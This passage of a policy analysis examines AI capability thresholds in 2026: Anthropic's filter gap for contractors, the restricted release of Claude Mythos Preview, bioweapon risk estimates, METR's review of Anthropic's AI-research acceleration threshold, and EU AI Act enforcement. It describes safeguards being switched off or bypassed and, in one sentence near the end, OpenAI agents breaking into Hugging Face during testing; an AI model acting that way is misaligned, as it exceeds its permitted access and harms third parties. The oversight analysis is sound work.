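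The cause was a software flag meant for internal use, which switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the unfiltered conversations never reached the people or systems that might have noticed a problem. Anthropic later used Claude Sonnet 5 to search everything the users had written, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing.

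That is a small number among 133 million exchanges, which suggests that attackers did not make much use of the gap. It is weaker evidence that nobody did, because someone with harmful aims could have disguised a question as routine work, and the search relied on a model to flag what looked harmful. The lack of an attack is also weak evidence, since such attacks are rare even without filtering.

In the February risk report, Anthropic had considered what would happen if its filters went down and a model answered harmful questions. It regarded such an outage as worse than a period when attackers could reliably get past the filters, and expected outages to be rare. The contractor gap had then existed for about nine months. Anthropic based its estimate of the remaining risk on how hard the filters were to defeat, but 50,000 people had access without filters.

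The August report also described contractors who had obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs in that case and judged the risk low. Mowshowitz agreed with the company that the longer gap was most worrying because there could be others like it. If somebody claimed to have got around the classifiers, he would now take seriously the idea that they had found traffic the classifiers did not cover. Anthropic raised its rating of the biological risk from "very low but not negligible" in February to "low" in August.

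If Opus 4 was above the threshold, these conversations were as dangerous as a missed crossing, even though Anthropic had treated the model as above it. The C/L rule can allow for this by counting only the harm that the safeguards avert in practice. In the earlier example, safeguards were worth applying above a 10% chance of crossing. If half the likely attackers could use an unfiltered route, the safeguards would avert half as much harm and be worth applying only above a 20% chance. The better response is usually to close the gap, which would probably cost far less than building the filters did. Regular checks that the filters are running should therefore be part of the duty.

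### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public because of a large increase in its abilities, according to the model's system card. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in their software. The programme included up to $100 million of free use. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* called this "differential access", or giving defenders a dangerous ability before attackers can get it.

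The UK AI Security Institute tested the model independently and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that it was a step up from earlier models, especially in simulated attacks with many stages. But the journalist Quinn reported that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems. An important part of the danger was therefore still uncertain when Anthropic restricted the model.

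Two months later, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence. It distinguished two skills that an attacker needs, finding a flaw in software and building an exploit that uses the flaw to break in. Epoch AI combined about 15 tests, most of which measure exploit building, into one index. On that index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% interval: 3 to 13 months), and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

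Sceptics had argued that GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview and that releasing GPT-5.5 had not led to a catastrophe. Epoch AI found two reasons the models had seemed tied. Some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview that was much weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and others used tests that both models had nearly saturated. The gap became clear only on newer, harder tests.

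Epoch AI was much less sure that the model was better at finding flaws. At 21 notable organisations, recorded serious vulnerabilities were 142% above the 2025 average in April and 262% above it in May. The model might have been exceptionally good at finding them, or companies might have suddenly spent far more on looking. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false positives in curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI tools on it.

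### What the delay cost defenders and what it bought

The restriction gave Anthropic's partners a head start. If other developers' models improved along the trend, they would match Mythos Preview's ability to build exploits around November 2026, or between July 2026 and May 2027 using the ends of Epoch AI's interval. A rival already ahead of the trend could shorten the head start. OpenAI's Astra, for example, came out in September.

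The partners appear to have used the time well. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, claimed that leading models had done a year's worth of penetration testing in under three weeks. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, rated Mythos Preview on par with elite security researchers. When a large software company fixes a flaw, customers who never had access to the model also benefit, but only once they install the fix. Publishing a fix can also show attackers where unpatched systems are weak.

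The delay left organisations outside the programme to defend their own software with weaker tools. The harm depended on how well others had already checked that software, and would have been close to nothing for a project like curl. A hospital or small company with poorly tested software of its own might have found many more flaws with access, and no large software company would have fixed those on its behalf. Outsiders still had some useful tools, since the security startup AISLE claims that even some small, openly available models can recognise several of the vulnerabilities that Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. However, recognising a flaw can be easier than finding it in a large body of code.

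The vulnerability counts measure how much partners found, but not how many attacks the restriction prevented or how many an excluded organisation could have prevented with the model. Epoch AI's distinction between finding flaws and building exploits suggests that keeping Mythos Preview from the public probably held back attackers more than outside defenders. Access to the model gave an attacker a large new advantage in building exploits. A defender who mainly needed to find flaws may have gained less over existing tools, although the model raised fewer false positives and was better at judging which flaws were serious, which saves human time.

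Anthropic's decision in April not to release the model without restrictions is the clearest case of a precaution that later evidence supports. Epoch AI concluded that if such hacking abilities became widely available, companies would have to fix flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. An unrestricted release would effectively have been a missed crossing. The company did not include hacking among the main threats in its August risk report, so it acted on its judgement of this model more than on a fixed threshold. The same evidence does not justify keeping defenders out indefinitely, and security teams can now apply for the advanced hacking abilities of Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme.

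### Why the harm remains mostly a judgement

Researchers can measure much of the burden of a false alarm, including how many questions a filter blocks and how much computing power it uses. In hacking, they can also learn something about harm, because attacks happen constantly and people count the flaws involved. Attacks with serious biological weapons have been rare and have caused limited casualties, so researchers have no record from which to calculate how many casualties a better model would cause or a filter would prevent.

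The size of a possible catastrophe is the easier part of L to estimate. Anthropic cites research that put the total harm of COVID-19 to the United States at about $16 trillion, with a range of $10 trillion to $22 trillion. The probability is far less certain. For attacks by well-resourced groups using new biological weapons, Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic multiplied three estimates in its August report:

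- each group has a 1–10% chance of trying to make such a weapon;
- each attempt has a 1–10% chance of success;
- a successful group has a 5–20% chance per decade of using or accidentally releasing it.

With ten such groups, the total chance would be between 1 in 20,000 and 1 in 50 per decade, a 400-fold range. Mowshowitz quoted estimates spanning the same range and thought that even the highest was too low, given how often states have pursued such weapons and how easily an accident could release one.

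Suppose the harm would be $16 trillion and a developer's safeguards would remove 1% of the risk if its model were above the threshold. At 1 in 50, L is $3.2 billion, and safeguards costing $100 million over the decade are worth applying if the chance of a crossing is above about 3%. At 1 in 20,000, L is only $8 million, and the same safeguards are not worth applying even if the model is certainly above the threshold. Measuring the model's abilities better would not resolve this disagreement. The 1% is also a guess, because it depends on what attackers would do without this model.

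*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), cited in Anthropic's February report, discusses converting capability tests into estimates of risk. From preliminary analysis, Anthropic thought AI could materially increase the likelihood of an attack, but that the methods left a great deal of uncertainty. A laboratory trial can improve one input to these estimates by measuring how much a model helps a novice, but it can't measure how many novices want to make a weapon.

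Records of misuse are also hard to interpret. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes notable cases that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, none involved its Fable or Mythos models. Those models' stronger safeguards may have deterred attackers, or attackers may have preferred cheaper models or escaped detection. If a precaution prevents an attack, that attack never appears in the data, so the outcome looks the same as a false alarm.

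People can therefore reach opposite conclusions about how to respond to the same weakness. In June 2026, Anthropic shut down Mythos 5 and Fable 5 because of a government order (Crosman, 2026, *Anthropic shuts down Mythos 5, Fable 5 due to government order*). The government said it was responding to the risk that users could get past the models' safeguards, a risk Anthropic considered minimal.

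## Who decides that a threshold is crossed: Anthropic's AI research threshold in 2026

Anthropic's AI research threshold concerns a danger that starts inside the company, where staff and AI agents use existing models to build better ones, whereas filters for biology and hacking limit what outsiders can do with a model. The key concern in *Autonomy Threat Models* is a feedback loop in which AI development speeds up further AI development, which could bring rapid and destabilising gains. Anthropic holds most of the evidence about the strength of this loop and also decides whether it is strong enough to cross the threshold.

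In February 2026, Anthropic found that it was below its AI research threshold. It then changed the threshold's definition twice and let METR examine its internal data for eleven weeks, before announcing in November that it had reached the threshold. Even with that access, METR's estimate ranged from clearly below the threshold to clearly above it.

### How the definition changed

In February, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, but warned that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective. SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026) quotes the company as saying that when it released Opus 4.5, it "knew future models would be close" to the threshold and therefore promised sabotage risk reports for them. Anthropic published the 53-page report on Opus 4.6 on 11 February, although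 no finding required it to. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the report with access to the unredacted text.

In April, version 3.1 of the policy gave the threshold two conditions, either of which was enough. Anthropic likewise described the danger as AI that could "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large, top-tier research teams. The company could therefore reach the threshold while people still did part of the work. METR pointed out in May that the February argument had missed this possibility.

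The July version replaced this with a numerical test. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases its two conditions, which both have to be met:

- **Rate:** Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to AI research.
- **Cause:** this is plausibly attributable to AI automating the research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

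These conditions require different strengths of evidence. Anthropic needs an estimate precise enough to distinguish 1.9 from 2.1 to apply the rate condition, but only a plausible attribution to meet the cause condition. Suppose the company thinks there is a 40% chance that progress has doubled, and a 40% chance that AI is the main reason for any speed-up. It could hardly claim to observe or expect a doubling, but it would have to admit that AI was a plausible cause. Doubt therefore keeps the company below the threshold only when it is about the rate. Anthropic can also meet the rate condition by expecting a doubling it has not yet observed, so whether the condition is met depends on how far ahead the company looks and how sure it has to be.

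Doubling the pace of progress is also harder than doubling the speed of researchers. On 8 July, the day the new version took effect, METR (2026) published rough estimates of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's researchers. One formula was

researcher speed-up = M^β

where M is the increase in code output and β is the share of researchers' time that went on coding before AI. If output had risen eightfold and coding had taken half their time, the speed-up was 8^0.5, or about 2.8. Other versions of the calculation gave 2.3 to 2.9, with the lower figures assuming that AI speeds up low-stakes code more than high-stakes code. METR warned that new code may not be equivalent to old code, for example because it is more verbose.

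Even if researchers really worked 2.8 times as fast, the pace of progress would not necessarily double, because they also need computing power for their experiments. If half of progress came from researchers' work and half from computing power that AI did not increase, the same kind of formula would give a speed-up in progress of 2.8^0.5, or about 1.7. If Anthropic had defined the threshold by researchers' speed, it might already have crossed it in July.

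Anthropic had a good case for revising the definition, because the saturated tests and small staff survey behind the February finding could no longer settle whether the threshold had been crossed. A company can recalculate its rate of progress with every new model, and that rate is closer to what would make the feedback loop dangerous. The factor of two also predates July. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a higher research threshold, which the company would reach if effective compute grew as much in one year as it would in two years at the average rate from 2018 to 2024.

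But the July version compares current progress with the fastest sustained earlier rate, which is harder to double than an average. Outsiders also could not treat Anthropic's February and August findings as measurements against the same standard. And the company was already very close to the new threshold when it set it. Anthropic did declare a crossing four months later, so the revision did not let it avoid the threshold for long, but nobody outside the company could have known that in July.

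### The August finding

Anthropic published its next risk report on 14 August, covering models up to 15 July. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged into its products, and that this had made research significantly faster. Anthropic concluded that it had not met the threshold and that the risk was low, but with less confidence than before because its tests were saturating.

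The public version of the report described the speed-up as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Anthropic's best guess there was slightly under two, and the company suspected that even this was an overestimate, but it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private report that one of the leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

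METR's suggestion matters because no available method can distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the best guess were 1.97 and the typical error were about 25%, the chance of being above 2 would be about 48%. Anthropic believed its estimate was probably too high, which lowers that chance, but not enough to rule out that the threshold had been crossed. The company published which side of the threshold its best guess fell on, but not how close it was.

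METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It also found it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called Anthropic's "early warning threshold". Both judgements can be true, because an early warning should come before the danger itself. However, a company that reports a low risk and an uncrossed threshold together may encourage readers to treat them as one finding.

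### How METR measured the pace of progress

METR published a longer assessment on the same day, Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The investigation inside Anthropic ran from 12 August to 29 October and took the equivalent of about 2.5 full-time METR staff. They held about 15 interviews and examined data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR did not ask for or receive access to try the unreleased models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

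The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score per model. The index assumes that

benchmark result = σ(α(C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply results improve with capability, and σ is the logistic function that METR also uses for time horizons. Fitting all the results together puts every model on one scale, even when two models took different tests. Hard benchmarks take over from easy ones as models improve, so the index can keep rising after individual tests saturate.

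METR could also include models that Anthropic had never released, dating each from the day it became available to most employees. Scores after October 2025 rose about 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) estimates the recent trend on METR's chart at about 29 points a year, which at that ratio implies about 15 a year before October 2025.

The interval covers only uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. When METR varied that assumption, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well.

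Lewis's argument that capability scores lack a meaningful scale is a much bigger problem here than for an ordinary threshold, which needs only an ordering of models. To say that progress has doubled, a developer has to compare the points gained by weaker models in 2024 with those gained by stronger models in 2026, so a point must represent the same amount of progress at both ends of the scale. If the index exaggerates recent gains by a quarter, the 29 points become about 23 and the ratio falls from 1.9 to 1.5, even though every model keeps its rank.

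The choice of baseline matters just as much. When METR included models from all developers, the ratio fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are. In the first case, 1.9 could exaggerate the acceleration; in the second, 1.4 could understate it. Anthropic's progress was also relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which makes the later increase look larger.

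The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation in the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*. The industry's leading scores began rising about twice as fast in the second half of 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. The same training method may therefore have doubled each company's rate of improvement once, with Anthropic's doubling coming later. Epoch AI had also found that three of four measures of AI capability had accelerated, apparently because of reasoning models. If OpenAI's rate after 2024 was the fastest sustained rate before AI helped much with research, Anthropic may be well short of doubling it.

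The public models alone could also be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos Preview, followed by a return to Anthropic's old pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, argues that the internal models rule this out. dprkay agrees that a jump alone does not fit the data, but found that a jump followed by a pace 1.63 times the old one fits quite well. If so, Anthropic made about as much progress over the year as METR estimated, but its sustained rate was still below the threshold.

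METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

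Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI, but the cause condition did not require them to. Even if METR's 80% were twice the true figure, AI would plausibly be a substantial cause. Nostalgebraist's explanation could rule out the cause condition only if it accounted for nearly all of the speed-up. It is a stronger objection to the rate condition, because it suggests a faster baseline.

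### From an uncertain estimate to a declared crossing

Anthropic had already warned investors in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the policy that the company had crossed it. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Cotra's conclusion is reasonable if METR's central judgement of "about twice" is enough. It is weaker if Anthropic has to show that the true rate is at least double, because METR's main index estimate was 1.9 and several alternatives were much lower.

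Anthropic settled the matter four days later, in an amended filing on 10 November. It stated that it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than "what we have observed from current models". A company already improving its models about 1.9 times as fast as before needs to expect only slightly more acceleration to reach two times. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

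Because the definition includes expectations, Anthropic can act before the evidence is complete. A trend becomes visible only after several models, and by then the company has already used them in its research. The definition also gives the company a lot of discretion, because forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Anthropic gave METR forecasts of a future model's results, but it redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks from the public version. The same kind of forecast could have justified declaring the threshold crossed in August, when the private estimate was already close to two.

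Anthropic's published figures lagged behind what the company knew. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic reported a speed-up of 1.5 or more in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, about six weeks before METR's assessment, and about 1.7 in the card for a Haiku model. Including the newest internal models raised the estimate to about 1.9. Anyone relying on released models would have concluded later than Anthropic that the company was close to the threshold.

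### When each approach would have acted

METR did not give a probability that the true rate was above two. If its range of 1.3 to 3 were a 90% interval and the uncertainty were lognormal, the median would be about 1.97 and the chance of exceeding two about 48%. With the best estimate so close to the threshold, a more precise measurement would not necessarily make it clearer whether the threshold had been crossed. If METR halved the width of the interval on the logarithmic scale, to between 1.6 and 2.4, the chance would still be about 46%.

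| Approach | Evidence that would have triggered action | When | What Anthropic would have had to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precautionary default | A sign of crossing, with no confident way to rule it out | February on a strict reading, August at the latest | Apply the threshold's safeguards |
| Burden of proof | No adequate argument that the model was below the threshold | February | Restrict the model until it had one |
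| Duties in stages | Early signs of faster research | Closer testing from February, preparation by August | Bring in outside assessors, then build safeguards |
| Risk reports | Anthropic's own conclusion | A report in August, a declared crossing in November | Explain the risk, and delay only under certain conditions |

The precautionary default would have been easiest to apply in August. At a 48% chance that the company is above the threshold, safeguards are worth their cost if they would avert a little over twice that cost in harm when it is above. Even a 20% chance would justify safeguards that would avert more than five times their cost. The harm is hard to estimate for a feedback loop that has never run to its end, but few people who take the danger seriously would put the ratio of harm averted to cost below two. The ratio could well be lower for a long halt, because its cost would be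 so large.

Requiring the developer to prove safety would have led to the earliest action but also had the greatest drawbacks. A strict rule would have restricted Opus 4.6 in February for lack of a good argument, although METR agreed that the risk was very low. By November, Anthropic could not have satisfied the rule, because reasonable versions of the same analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.

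Adding duties in stages would have suited this case best. Opus 4.6 had already exceeded Anthropic's score for closer scrutiny of its research abilities, so outside assessors could have started in the spring instead of on 12 August. An eleven-week assessment that began in April would have finished before the company revised its definition in July and before the August report. A result of "about two" would have been more informative to the public at that point than "not yet". The assessment would have been much less burdensome than a delay, although METR would have had fewer models from which to estimate the trend.

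Under the risk report approach, crossing the threshold did not force Anthropic to stop, because its promise to delay also depends on its competitors. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reports that Anthropic afterwards announced, on 30 November, a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help improve the next one. It also delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. The 14-day wait gives staff some time to examine a new model, but on its own it does little to slow the loop in which each model helps improve the next, because time horizons grow by about 9% in 14 days at METR's estimated doubling time of 3.6 months.

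### Who checks the company's answer

Anthropic's policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the company has concluded that it crossed the AI research threshold and has heavily redacted the report. If the company concludes that it has not yet crossed the threshold, the policy does not require anyone outside to check that conclusion. The requirement did not apply in August, when an outside opinion would have been most useful. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have requested a review, but Constantin reported that it had not.

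METR examined the August finding because Anthropic invited it to. Anthropic deserves credit for this, since METR went on to publish a less comfortable answer than the company's own. But a company can withdraw an invitation, or offer one only when it expects to like the result. A rule could instead require review whenever the company's own estimate came within, say, 25% of the threshold, whatever the company concluded. Anthropic's private estimate in August would have triggered a review under such a rule.

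The terms of METR's reviews changed during the year. Its review of a different section of the August report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on the company's internal version. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments. For the November assessment, METR had far more data and sole control of its methods and conclusions. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on the redacted information.

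Anthropic used that right extensively. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative in reaching them. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it could not describe some redactions clearly without revealing what they covered. It acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". This was much less of a problem in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Except where METR noted otherwise, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

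Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This reason is stronger for AI research than for most other dangers. Competitors may be able to use evidence of how AI speeds up research to speed up their own, which would worsen the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. But the same information is commercially valuable, so Anthropic would want to hide it even if publishing it were safe. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how many of the redactions were needed for safety. Sam McCandlish, one of the two officers who normally approve the company's risk reports, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

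METR is partly independent of the AI companies whose models it assesses. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR runs on donations and does not accept payment for its work. METR states that AI companies, including Anthropic, have given it access and free tokens, the units in which companies meter the use of their models. It used the tokens mostly for data analysis in the November assessment. Its dependence on access probably matters more, because it could not do this kind of work if companies withdrew that access. There is little sign in the findings that METR softened its conclusions, since it contradicted Anthropic on whether the July models might have crossed the threshold.

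METR's result also went against its team's expectations. Mowshowitz writes that the team had not expected substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that the assessors simply found what they were looking for. Some people at METR now think the threshold has clearly been crossed, but the team that did the assessment was not unanimous even about the rate.

Expertise is harder to separate from the company. METR needed Anthropic's researchers to explain many of the internal figures, and much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The people who understand this evidence best work for Anthropic or its rivals. An official without their background would probably have had to choose between Anthropic's interpretation and METR's with no basis for preferring either.

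Within days, critics tested the public part of METR's argument. Dprkay redrew the chart with different trend lines, and nostalgebraist compared Anthropic's acceleration with OpenAI's. Neither could examine the evidence that METR considered most important, which may resolve their objections or strengthen them. A second team with METR's access and a duty of confidentiality could examine it without revealing anything to competitors. Mowshowitz would go further and have Congress subpoena Anthropic for the full assessment and whatever else the company knows.

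## What the law requires when a capability estimate is uncertain

METR could publicly disagree with Anthropic's August finding but had no power to overrule it. A law can give a public authority that power, or impose duties that do not depend on the disputed measurement. The European Union does some of both. California and New York mainly require large developers to publish their own rules and follow them, so a developer's duties when the evidence is unclear depend on the rules it has written.

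### Compute as the first trigger in Europe

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on providers, the companies that develop AI models and put them on the EU market, if their general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". This means large-scale risk specific to the most advanced models. These providers must evaluate their models, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The European Commission's *Article 51* and *Article 52*, which include amendments up to 27 July 2026, give the current rules for deciding which models belong to this class.

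Under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is classed as posing systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Establishing this directly would require testing the model. The Act instead presumes it once training has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a figure the provider can estimate in advance. The European Commission, which enforces these rules, expects providers to make that estimate before the main training run starts (*Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, 2025). A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold, even if tests of the model's capabilities are inconclusive.

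Article 52 allows the provider to argue that its model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk. Under the guidelines, the provider bears the burden of producing the evidence and should submit actual or forecast benchmark results. The Commission also strongly advises including details such as the model's architecture, training methods and expected use of tools. If the Commission drafts a rejection, the provider can respond before the final decision. The provider's arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question, so a model with inconclusive test results remains classified as posing systemic risk.

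A provider cannot escape the class by pointing to its safeguards, since the Commission counts those as a way of managing the risk and not as evidence that there is none. Nor can it gain time by objecting, because the duties apply while the Commission considers the arguments. (The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the Act differently.)

The Act therefore places the burden of proof on the provider and adds a precautionary default. This suits the measurement problem because the strongest models, which are the hardest to test, also tend to use the most compute. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) noted that the Act's compute threshold covered every frontier model of the time. Providers of weaker models, on which existing tests still work, have the best chance of a successful rebuttal. They need to show only that their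 models rank below the leaders, and benchmarks are better at ranking models than at measuring how close one is to being dangerous.

### What training compute misses

The presumption identifies models that are probably advanced, but not necessarily dangerous. The Commission called compute an "imperfect proxy" for capabilities when it set a lower threshold, 10^23 operations, for classifying a model as general-purpose. In *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), the Commission acknowledged that some less advanced models may also pose systemic risks, for example because they reach many people or because scaffolding makes them more capable.

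Better training methods also weaken the link between compute and capability. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If a model takes 3 × 10^25 operations to train today, an equally capable one would take about 3.3 × 10^24 in two years, and the presumption would not apply to it. The Commission could still designate the newer model as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. But it would have to make the case itself, and would face the measurement problem that the compute threshold had avoided.

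The threshold also covers more models than intended. The experts who chaired the drafting of the EU's safety code, discussed below, assumed that the duties would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the code, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10^25 operations within a few years. By April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass it in the coming months and reported that the Commission had not committed to an update (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). The law firm Pinsent Masons describes updating the threshold when necessary as a statutory duty. In an internal note summarised in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), the Commission made a review of the compute threshold a priority for the year but postponed work on the systemic-risk criteria.

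Raising the threshold would reduce false alarms, but it could also exempt dangerous models. The Commission expects the standard for "most advanced" to rise as models improve. Once competitors overtake a model, its provider could argue that it no longer belongs in the class, even if it can still help a novice make a weapon.

### The safety margin in the EU code

Once a model is in the class, its provider must assess the risk, so it can no longer avoid measuring capabilities. The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet this duty. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the relevant part and the chairs' statement.

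Companies that sign the code must define risk tiers for at least four dangers: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large-scale hacking and harmful manipulation. The tiers work much like capability thresholds. They must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be above the level the model has reached. Each company chooses its own tiers and decides how much risk is acceptable.

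When it compares a model with these tiers, the company must add a safety margin that takes account of several sources of error:

- the model may improve after the assessment;
- the testers may not have brought out its full ability;
- similar assessments may have been wrong in the past;
- somebody may get past the safeguards or switch them off.

A result just below a tier is therefore not enough. But the code requires only an "appropriate" margin and does not specify a size or a confidence level.

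If the company can't conclude that the risk is acceptable, it must not continue to develop, release or use the model until it has made the risk acceptable. It must take measures such as adding safeguards or restricting access, then repeat the assessment. The same applies if it can foresee that the risk will soon become unacceptable. If the model is already on the market, the company may have to withdraw or recall it.

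The company also has to justify its decision to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission. Its report must explain the margin it used and the conditions under which its reasoning would fail. The AI Office normally receives the report by the time the model is released, redacted only where national security law requires. For its most capable models, the company generally has to update the report every six months. Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is at least as safe as one already assessed or the company cannot find anyone qualified. If it cannot find anyone, it must treat the lack of an outside test as a further source of uncertainty. Anthropic's policy, by contrast, requires no outside check when the company finds that it is below its AI research threshold.

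The code draws on all four approaches. The company must justify its decision, and the margin makes doubt count against going ahead. The tiers tie safeguards to rising capabilities, and the reports arrive regularly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that fixing the tiers in advance prevents companies from adjusting their tolerance for risk just before a release. This is only partly true, because a company can revise its framework if it records how and why and sends the AI Office the new version within five business days. An unjustified change would be easier to spot, but the AI Office would still have to challenge it.

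Anthropic's AI research threshold would be awkward to use as a tier. The code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of risk, but it requires tiers based on a model's capabilities, and Anthropic's threshold is a rate of progress across the company. If the AI Office accepted the threshold anyway, adding a 2% margin to the speed-up of 1.97 that METR calculated from Anthropic's August data would have raised it above two.

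### What the Commission can enforce

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had signed the code by August 2025, and xAI had signed only its safety chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign. A company that refuses must still comply with the Act and find another way to show that it has assessed and reduced the risk. The Commission can fine a company for breaching the Act, but not for breaching the code itself.

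The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026. According to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026), the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market, and fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million.

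If the European Commission doubts a developer's measurement of a model, it can measure the model itself. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it demand the model's weights and source code, and as much access as the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging, so that the developer cannot watch the tests. It may appoint outside experts, after checking whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. METR had none of these powers at Anthropic and depended on an invitation.

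The Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings, but only if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has broken the Act. Uncertainty about the model's abilities is not enough by itself, so the Commission would probably have to argue that the provider's assessment was too weak to meet its legal duties.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). On 11 September, a Commission spokesperson said the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. The Commission has few staff to support such a decision.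 Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, put the evaluation unit at 36 staff, while the code's chairs had recommended 100 for the AI safety unit.

The Act is weakest for models that a company never releases. Zhang Ying (2026, *Internet Law Review*) points out that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, so it is unclear whether the duties cover a model like the ones OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Commission's guidelines narrow this gap by treating a model's life as starting with its main training run, so the duties can cover the development of a model that the company later releases. The guidelines do less to cover models used only internally, which AI research thresholds mainly concern.

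### California and New York

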